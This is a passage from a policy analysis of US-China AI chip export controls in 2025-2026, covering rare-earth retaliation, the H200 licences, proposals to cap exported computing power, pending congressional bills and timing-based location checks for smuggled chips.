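That understanding lasted about three months. On 29 September the bureau's "affiliates rule" took effect. Until then, a Chinese company on the Entity List could often get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms (DLA Piper, 2025). It covered all kinds of technology, including chips and chipmaking tools. The list had also been growing fast. CSIS counts an average of 10 Chinese companies added each year from 2014 to 2018 and 264 in 2024, though many of the recent ones had helped Russia evade export controls.

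On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls, most of which would start in December. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required companies anywhere in the world to get Chinese permission before exporting certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A $1,000 motor part made in Germany would have needed a Chinese licence to go to the United States if its magnet contained a dollar's worth of Chinese dysprosium. The ministry said it would normally refuse licences for foreign militaries, blacklisted companies and the subsidiaries those companies controlled. It would decide case by case on materials for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for advanced memory, and for AI research with potential military uses.

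Chinese officials had copied much of this from American law. Geopolitechs points out that the chip thresholds are almost identical to those in the US controls, and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the ownership test mirrors the affiliates rule. Beijing was now claiming authority over foreign goods made with Chinese metals, as Washington had long done with foreign goods made with American technology.

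In remarks published by MOFCOM on 12 October, a spokesperson called the controls a normal refinement of Chinese law, but also complained about American conduct since trade talks in Madrid the month before. In just 20 days, the spokesperson said, the United States had blacklisted more Chinese companies, introduced the affiliates rule and pressed on with port fees for Chinese ships. The affiliates rule therefore seems to have been the main trigger, but it probably explains the timing of China's controls better than their content. Officials had probably drafted the controls well before the rule appeared, since the two came only ten days apart, most of them a national holiday in China, and the spokesperson said the ministry had already assessed the effects on supply chains and notified other governments.

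President Trump responded on 10 October by threatening a 100% tariff and export controls on all critical software, as Caixin's *Beijing Defends Rare Earth Curbs as U.S. Threatens New Tariffs* (2025) reported. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and they agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for the same period. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was acting "in return for the suspension" of China's controls. Trump also dropped the tariff threat, Fortune (2025) reported.

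Pillsbury notes that the truce did not suspend China's April licensing requirements or its ban on selling dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military. In November 2026 the two governments extended their suspensions of other restrictions to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

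### How much of this was about chips

Tariffs explain the April licences, and the Ascend guidance probably explains the halt in May. The affiliates rule was an export control, but it covered far more than chips. Chip controls alone therefore did not cause the rare-earth crisis, but tariffs alone do not easily explain why Chinese officials kept complaining about export controls from May onwards.

An episode from before the tariffs is cleaner evidence that chip controls alone can provoke retaliation. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration announced its curbs on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three metals have military uses, and gallium and germanium are also used in chips. Wang (2026) reports in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* that China has suspended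 the ban too, until 27 January 2027.

But China mostly retaliated against new American restrictions and tolerated old ones. The ban on selling it chips such as the H100 was in force during both rounds of the dispute, and neither deal lifted it. President Trump approved sales of the later H200 only afterwards. So keeping an existing control seems less provocative than adding one. This weakens the restrainers' argument for repealing the old controls, because repeal might not have prevented the clashes of 2025.

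It is also awkward for supporters of the controls, who can't easily leave them unchanged. The loopholes that Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute pointed to help explain escalation, because a government that wants the controls to succeed has to keep extending them, and each extension gives China a new reason to retaliate. American officials saw the affiliates rule, for example, as closing a loophole, but Chinese officials saw it as an attack on thousands more companies.

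### The security dilemma and Triolo's warning

Scholars of international relations would call this a security dilemma, in which each state's defensive steps alarm the other even if neither wants a conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when defensive and offensive preparations look alike and when attacking first brings an advantage.

AI chips are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. The same cluster can train a model to design drugs or to pick targets, so the United States denies chips to civilian companies in case the Chinese army benefits. Chinese officials have similar trouble telling whether American rules are meant to slow Chinese weapons or to hold back the whole country, especially after Jake Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible.

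The effects of an export control can outlast the control itself. When the United States cut off China's access to chip-design software in May 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese suppliers, and CSIS reports that the urgency remained after Washington lifted the restriction a few weeks later.

The technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks this spiral could end in war. The Cairo Review published his essay, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in mid-2025, before the autumn round. He partly blames advocates of compute governance. He argues that their early work aimed to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, but that by 2022 it had become a justification for slowing China down. Many in Washington also believed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

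Triolo considers this belief dangerous even if it is false. Neither government would know exactly how close the other was to AGI. A government that thought it was about to lose permanently might attack the other's data centres with hackers or missiles. Governments might also give most of their chips to one or two favoured companies, which would then become obvious targets.

He also argues that global rules on AI safety can't work without China, and that American policy has blocked progress towards them. Blacklisting, for example, makes it harder for Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences. This argument should worry safety advocates even if they don't expect a war. He wants the two governments to set up talks on AGI, and suggests easing controls on chips used for inference to build confidence. He would also invite Chinese companies into the Frontier Model Forum, an industry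 group in which leading AI developers discuss safety.

The chip controls surely make cooperation on AI safety harder, but "blocked" is too strong. China attended the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, in November 2023, about two weeks after Washington tightened the controls, and signed its declaration. Triolo himself says the process made a lot of progress over 18 months, and the controls were in force throughout.

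His claim that the companies developing China's best models have little or no connection to its military is also weak. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) draws on a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, in which DeepSeek appears repeatedly. DeepSeek may be a civilian company, but the military wants its models. American officials therefore have a real security reason for the controls, which better communication alone would not remove.

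The warning about attacks on data centres is harder to assess. Such an attack would depend on a government believing that its rival is close to a decisive advantage, and chip controls are only one source of that belief. American companies' own predictions of superhuman AI would alarm Beijing even if China could buy every Nvidia chip it wanted. The controls do add to the danger in one way, because a country that is behind has fewer peaceful ways to catch up if it can't buy chips. But two closely matched rivals might each fear that the other was about to pull ahead, so it isn't obvious which situation is more dangerous.

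### What concessions teach

Defenders of the controls reply that China was building the means to retaliate anyway. In 2010 Japanese companies complained that China had stopped shipping them rare earths during a dispute over islands. China passed an Export Control Law in 2020, modelled heavily on the American system, and in 2023 began requiring licences to export materials such as gallium, germanium and graphite. The chip controls can't have caused the law, because it came two years before them, although earlier American measures against ZTE and Huawei may well have encouraged it.

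China has also used these powers against other countries. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan, and CSIS reports that rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78% in the first two months. Repealing the American chip rules would still leave China able to restrict these exports.

How China responds when the United States gives way depends on what Chinese leaders want. Easing the controls should calm them if they mainly want security, but it should bring more threats if they want an advantage and find that threats work. Jervis described both patterns, and a policy suited to one makes the other worse.

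The autumn 2025 truce suggests that China will trade restraint for restraint, since both suspensions lasted the full year and the governments then extended them. The preceding months offer weaker evidence for the pessimists. Washington eased H20 sales in the summer, and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) observes that Beijing announced sweeping controls in October instead of easing its own. But Washington introduced the affiliates rule in between, apparently in breach of the June understanding, so China may have been retaliating for a broken promise.

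In return, the United States nearly froze new controls. CSIS judged in 2026 that Washington had effectively paused every export-control action that might seem to affect China. Bresnick describes the administration as "spooked" by the rare-earth controls and fears that it is giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. A freeze makes the chip controls less effective, because companies keep finding ways around them. It also makes allies harder to persuade. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict their own companies partly at Washington's request, and must now wonder whether Washington will trade away its own controls.

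The truce offers only a little encouragement to safety advocates who want a negotiated slowdown. Each government could easily check the other's compliance, because regulations are public and importers notice quickly when shipments stop. A promise not to train a particular AI model would be far harder to check.

### Taiwan

The escalation argument is most serious when applied to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own and where TSMC makes the logic wafers for the leading American AI chips. Some people think China's dependence on Taiwanese chips helps protect the island, an idea known as the silicon shield. An invasion would probably wreck the factories or cut them off from their foreign suppliers, so China would lose chips it needs. But if American rules already stop China from buying the best ones, it has less to lose from an invasion.

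Triolo also writes that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips from TSMC, it might take action against Taiwan that it "would not otherwise have considered". Closing TSMC's factories there would hurt American AI much more than Chinese AI if China by then relied on its own chips.

The controls probably weaken the shield only a little. They cover the most capable AI chips, a tiny share of all chips, and Chinese manufacturers still buy many other kinds from Taiwan. A war would cut off those supplies and disrupt most of China's foreign trade, and it might mean fighting the United States. Compared with that, losing access to the best AI chips would be a minor deterrent. It would be a major one only if Chinese leaders thought AI would decide the balance of power, and in that case they would also have more reason to attack, as Triolo fears.

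Dependence on trade doesn't reliably keep the peace. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that it does so only while a state expects the trade to continue. A state that expects to be cut off has a reason to fight before it grows weaker. The standard example is Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after Washington cut off its oil. But Japan could hope to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia, whereas China could not run TSMC's factories for long without foreign machines, parts and software. Attacking Taiwan might deny chips to the Americans, but it would not secure a supply for China.

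If Copeland is right, selling China more chips would not do much to protect Taiwan either, unless China trusted the sales to continue. Bresnick thinks it doesn't, because Chinese leaders know that the US could cut them off at any time. He expects them to keep subsidising their own chip industry whatever the US sells them this year.

The events of 2025 are good evidence that new technology controls can set off economic retaliation, and that both governments find it too expensive to keep up for long. They are poor evidence about war, because each government could undo its measures by publishing a notice, which is not true of a missile strike or a blockade. Rare earths also gave China a way to hurt the United States without using force. The United States is now trying to develop its own supply, which would make it harder to coerce but would also leave Chinese leaders with one less option short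 of war.

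## The H200 licences of December 2025 and what loosening achieved

On 8 December 2025, about six weeks after his truce with Xi Jinping, President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales had been, and it is the best test so far of what happens when the United States loosens its chip controls. Almost a year later, Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips, and few had reached mainland China, mostly because Beijing would not let them in.

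### The terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule in January. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 on the bureau's speed measure and has a memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory feeds data to the processor) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which scores about 15,800, the same as the H100, qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

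Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity that American customers need. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The bureau still refuses sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad by default.

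Trump also wanted 25% of the revenue for the government, which his administration collects as a tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as covering a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips first enter the United States for testing, where Nvidia pays the tariff, and then go on to China. Some commentators consider this arrangement an illegal licence fee.

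Restraint had little to do with the H200 licences, which pursued a hawkish aim by a method that suited chip sellers. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the official in charge of export controls said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", which is the goal restrainers distrust. Phillips-Robins (2025) explains in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that officials also hoped Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers and so deprive them of the money and experience they need to improve.

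### Why the number of chips mattered

The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip when Trump made his decision. Huawei does not expect to match it until late 2027. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that Huawei's own plans showed its 2026 chips performing worse than the 910C. This is consistent with Somala and Bye's estimate that this year's Ascend 950 has only half the speed of an H100. McGuire also calculates that the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip that China could legally buy before.

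Many of the world's largest AI clusters still use H200s, although the administration stressed that Blackwell had overtaken them. Developers can also make up for using older chips by buying more of them. McGuire thought Nvidia might sell China three million H200s in 2026, which would at least triple the computing power the country could add that year. The Institute for Progress put unrestricted demand at more than two million and estimated that sales on that scale would cut the American advantage from over 10:1 to between 1.2:1 and 5:1. Jake Sullivan, who had set the goal of the largest possible lead, told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts."

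Phillips-Robins, who advised the commerce secretary under President Biden, was less worried. He noted that Trump had promised Gulf countries millions of chips in May 2025, but the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000. He argued that if Washington licensed a few hundred thousand H200s, many would just replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad.

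### What reached China

He was right about the small volume of shipments, but Beijing was more responsible for it than Washington. By May 2026 the United States had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. China's main economic planning agency insisted on approving each purchase too, and in mid-July an American trade official told Congress that Nvidia had shipped very few chips.

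The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which relays a Financial Times report. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of them kept in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that officials had also told companies to use H200s for training and favour Chinese chips for inference, and that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

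Chinese companies wanted H200s. At the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not explain the halt. Beijing's import limits are the obvious explanation, but Nvidia also faced growing scrutiny in Washington. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*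 (2026).

If the chips sold for about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought 80,000 of them. An H200 is as fast as an H100, so they would have added about 4% to the roughly two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier calculation of delays, a 4% increase equals less than a week of growth. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would equal five or six weeks of growth, and two million chips more than three months. The licences therefore sped up Chinese AI very little, though they could have sped it up a good deal more if Beijing had wanted the chips.

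ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered over three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with the export rules. This order may matter more than the licensed sales. Its list price totals more than $35 billion, about fifteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in its last quarter of sales.

### What the United States got for it

There is no sign that the licences slowed China's drive for chip self-sufficiency. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that American restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports. That was a good argument when Washington was keeping Nvidia out, but in 2026 Beijing itself reserved much of the inference market for Chinese chips, while letting in a few H200s for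 the work that Huawei's chips do badly. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, had expected something like this. She wrote that China buys foreign chips to learn from them and intends to stop needing them as soon as it can.

This is evidence against the idea that selling chips will keep China dependent on them. By December 2025, however, Chinese companies had been through three years of controls, and American officials could revoke the new licences at any moment. Restrainers can fairly reply that the controls did lasting damage that a partial, revocable exception could not repair. If so, repealing the controls now would probably achieve less than they hope.

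The licences also didn't secure any cooperation on AI safety, mainly because the United States didn't ask for any. The January rule covers who may use the chips, but sets no conditions on how large a model the buyer trains or how the buyer tests it for dangers. Phillips-Robins found no sign that Trump had won anything from China in return. Trump had already secured the trade truce without offering chips, so China didn't agree to it in exchange for them. Phillips-Robins suggested approving the chips in small batches and holding back each batch until Beijing made progress on something else, such as rare-earth shipments. A government could in principle demand safety commitments the same way, but the H200 episode provides no evidence about whether China would accept.

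The licences improved tracking only slightly, because so few chips were delivered. A licensed H200 has a named buyer, a test record and a list of foreign users, all of which a smuggled one lacks, so inspectors might one day find a licensed chip that replaces a smuggled one. But Phillips-Robins doubts that the United States could stop chips changing hands once they are inside China.

But the licences gave allies another reason to resist American requests. Phillips-Robins argues that luring away Huawei's customers would work best alongside tighter limits on chipmaking machines, and the Dutch government would have to impose many of those limits on ASML.

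### Whether superintelligence is close

In February 2026, Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar, made a more general case for loosening in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. He started from the question of whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, which Sullivan and Tal Feldman had asked in Foreign Affairs a month earlier. Superintelligence here means AI that substantially surpasses people at every intellectual task.

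If superintelligence is only a few years away and requires the best American chips, delaying China by those few years could give the United States a permanent economic and military advantage, and MacCarthy accepts that a blockade might make sense. If superintelligence is not close, a blockade brings no such advantage. It shuts American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market, and Chinese chipmakers take their place. Meanwhile, Chinese developers keep producing capable models. MacCarthy says one of them, Zhipu's GLM-5, can write code about as well as American models and relies entirely on Chinese chips.

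MacCarthy thought superintelligence was not close, because progress had stalled. He wrote that scaling up models seemed to have "hit a wall" and that the leading ones had become hard to tell apart.

Later events have undercut that premise. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, that he had found with the company's AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with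 their safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

Rapid progress shows that MacCarthy was wrong about the plateau, but he could still be right that superintelligence is a long way off. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, though some may have brought their dates forward since.

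If it is, the short life of chips supports his argument somewhat. A compute lead matters most if the decisive years come soon. An H200 sold in 2026 will be scrap long before 2047, and by then China will have had two decades to build its own chip industry whatever Washington does.

But his argument depends too much on superintelligence. A model that can break into well-defended networks is already dangerous, and a country with more chips can run more copies of it. The bureau's original reasons for the controls were weapons and military planning, which don't require superintelligence either. If superintelligence is close, hawks should want tighter controls, since they want the United States to get there first. But a safety advocate who wants both countries to stop would have to weigh a longer American lead against the risk of driving away the Chinese government, whose agreement they need. Triolo's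 fear that a country might attack its rival's data centres is also most serious if superintelligence is close.

### Limiting total computing power

Because forecasts disagree so much, an export policy that did reasonably well whichever proved right would be useful. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, assume that the Trump administration wants to sell chips and ask how it could do so without giving up the US lead. They think the current rules depend too much on how good each chip is and too little on how many China ends up with. The 50% cap could still allow sales of up to two million H200s.

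They propose limiting both the quality and the number of exported chips. The chips should be no better than those China can already make in commercial quantities, so that Nvidia could compete with Huawei but Chinese developers would not automatically benefit from each advance in American chip design. The United States should also choose a ratio between its total computing power and China's, and sell only as many chips as that ratio allows.

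Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million. If American companies sell China another million, China's total doubles and the ratio falls from ten to five. Two million chips with half the speed would have the same effect. The table shows how many chips the United States could sell before the ratio falls to various levels, and the delay each ratio implies if each year computing power grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold.

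| H100-equivalents sold to China | China's total | American advantage | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 10 to 1 | 11 months |
| 250,000 | 1.25 million | 8 to 1 | 10 months |
| 1 million | 2 million | 5 to 1 | 8 months |
| 2 million | 3 million | 3.3 to 1 | 6 months |

Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the real ratio is between 9 and 12 to 1 and suggest aiming for 8 or 9 to 1. In the example, that would permit at most 250,000 chips and shorten the lead by about a month. Every chip that China made or smuggled in would count against the allowance. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter version in which sales stop whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1.

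The ratio is hard to measure. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Nobody knows exactly how many chips are smuggled in or how long chips last. Moolenaar proposes that American intelligence agencies produce an annual estimate, but Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and that one bad number would distort a whole year of sales. The choice of estimate could decide the whole policy. Epoch AI's figures imply that the five largest American owners had only about seven times as much computing power as China at the end of 2025. Unless other American owners make up the difference, neither version of the rule would allow any sales.

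Beijing might not want the chips either. It rationed the H200, which is clearly better than anything Huawei makes, so it has little reason to welcome large numbers of chips that are no better than Huawei's. The order for three million graphics cards suggests that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in bulk if officials let them. It also supports the case for capping quantity, because rules based on performance alone don't limit how many weaker chips China can buy.

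For restrainers, a fixed ratio is an improvement on "as large of a lead as possible" because it has a stopping point. But the policy would still be to keep China at an eighth or a ninth of American strength, which would be unlikely to reassure Beijing. The problem for safety advocates is that a ratio does not limit total computing power. The more chips American companies install, the more Nvidia may sell to China, which gives Nvidia another reason to want a faster build-up in the United States. If the American total in the example doubled to 20 million, an eight-to-one rule would let China's rise to 2.5 million.

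### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress is closer to adopting a simpler policy. The AI OVERWATCH Act, championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200. It also covers Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

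As of 5 December 2026, the act is not law. In July, lawmakers moved it into the annual defence bill with two other export-control measures, on tracking exported chips and on chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last the measures needed to go into the final text, which was due within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a similar measure removed.

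Huang appeared before Scott's committee on the same day. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that the world's AI should run on American technology, but that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than anyone else. A temporary ban on selling the newest chips is compatible with that position. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to go further and ban sales to China of both powerful chips and the machines that make them.

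American rules already keep Blackwell chips out of China, so the Blackwell ban would mainly stop a president from licensing them, as Trump did with the H200, or from offering them to Beijing as part of a wider deal. This should reassure allies who wonder whether Washington will abandon its own controls, but it would make it harder to trade chips for safety commitments.

Beijing is more likely to object to the remote-access provision, which could take away computing power that Chinese companies now rent legally. In 2025 China mostly retaliated against new restrictions of this kind. Its suspension of the broad rare-earth controls expires on 10 January 2027.

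## Location checks on exported chips and China's fear of backdoors

Another measure in the defence bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in China. Its sponsors want to catch smugglers. The measure also matters to safety advocates because a treaty limiting AI would need reliable records of where the chips are. But Chinese officials suspect that an American chip able to report its location could also spy on its owner or shut down on command.

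### The size of the smuggling problem

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had smuggled in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. Epoch AI raises that figure because much smuggling goes undetected, so more than half of its central estimate consists of chips that nobody has documented. The low end of its range, 290,000, would be right only if investigators had already found nearly everything.

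The other evidence is also indirect. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that some sellers listed implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $30,000 per H100, the difference would buy a little over 100,000 of them. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is very large, and smugglers are known to use the route.

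According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. In October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the indictment, which alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In cases like this, investigators usually reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

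In-person inspections don't always catch smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with the right labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

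### What the Chip Security Act would require

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, to help reveal illegal diversion. The original bill allowed 180 days.

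The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. It could require chips to signal their location, or settle for inspections or companies' own assurances. Rehman points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler would have time to prepare. The Super Micro case suggests this is a real weakness.

Chipmakers have fought the act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action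 Fund, which supports the act, notes that prototypes already run on H100s. It also complains that trade associations want proof the technology works worldwide before Congress requires anyone to deploy it.

Like the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act is not yet law, and its chances of passing this year depend on the final text of the defence bill.

### How a chip proves where it is

A GPS receiver would be a poor way to check a chip's location. Satellite signals barely penetrate a data centre's walls, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. IAPS prefers to measure how quickly a chip replies to a message.

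The check starts with a "landmark server", a trusted computer in a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge, such as an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it, and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and using a new number each time prevents anyone from recording a reply in advance.

The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 8 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 4 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 800 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away.

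One server can only place the chip somewhere inside a circle, but overlapping circles from several servers narrow the area. A technical outline that shares IAPS's title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that each server should send about 20 messages and keep the fastest reply time, since congestion can only slow a reply. It also recommends repeating the test over hours or days before accusing anyone. In Europe, researchers have located computers to within about 100 km using 80 landmark servers.

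The owner of a smuggled chip can delay its reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows. A chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a signal sent through fibre from Singapore, about 2,600 km away, so it could not pass a test that requires a reply within 8 milliseconds. IAPS therefore recommends a hard time limit, with inspectors treating any chip that misses it as possibly being in a forbidden country.

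Setting the limit is the hard part. Signals sent by radio or satellite link can travel 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious inspector would treat an 8-millisecond round trip as proof only that the chip is within 1,200 km. Ordinary internet traffic is much slower, partly because it takes detours. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and travelled 11,050 km instead of 7,500. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS suspects that more than half of the chips that are where they are supposed to be might fail a test based on 300 km per millisecond.

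Inspectors could instead measure how fast traffic normally moves in each region and draw tighter circles, but a smuggler could then cheat by using a faster connection. Suppose ordinary traffic covers only 100 km per millisecond, so inspectors take an 8-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is within 400 km. A chip on a direct private cable could be 800 km away. IAPS estimates that leasing such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk, about 78 miles, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is affordable for anyone smuggling chips by the thousand.

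The check should therefore work well in Malaysia and Singapore, which are on the main smuggling routes and far from China. It would work less well in Taiwan, which is about 130 km from the mainland at the nearest point, because a timing difference of only a millisecond or so could separate a chip in Taiwan from one on the mainland.

A smuggler could also steal a chip's secret key and have a computer in Malaysia answer for the chip in China, and the timing would look right. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying chips by physical quirks instead of stored keys. The method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests, but nobody has shown that it works on millions.

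The software is cheap by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would cost under $1 million to develop and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia has already built a version, which *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* describes as an optional update that times replies to Nvidia's own servers. Because the update is optional, smugglers are unlikely to install it.

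### What a location leaves out

A chip can't respond to a location check while it is boxed up, switched off or offline, so smugglers can hide its location by never connecting it to the internet. The chip would still work, and inspectors would know only that it had not checked in. Location checks mostly produce a list of suspicious chips that somebody has to investigate.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, similarly finds that timing checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. CSET recommends combining them with physical inspections and making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

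A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's local customers or train a model for a company with ties to China. The chip would pass a location check in either case. Chips that a Chinese laboratory rents in Malaysia would also pass, and the rental may be legal. An American check on exports does not cover the chips Huawei makes.

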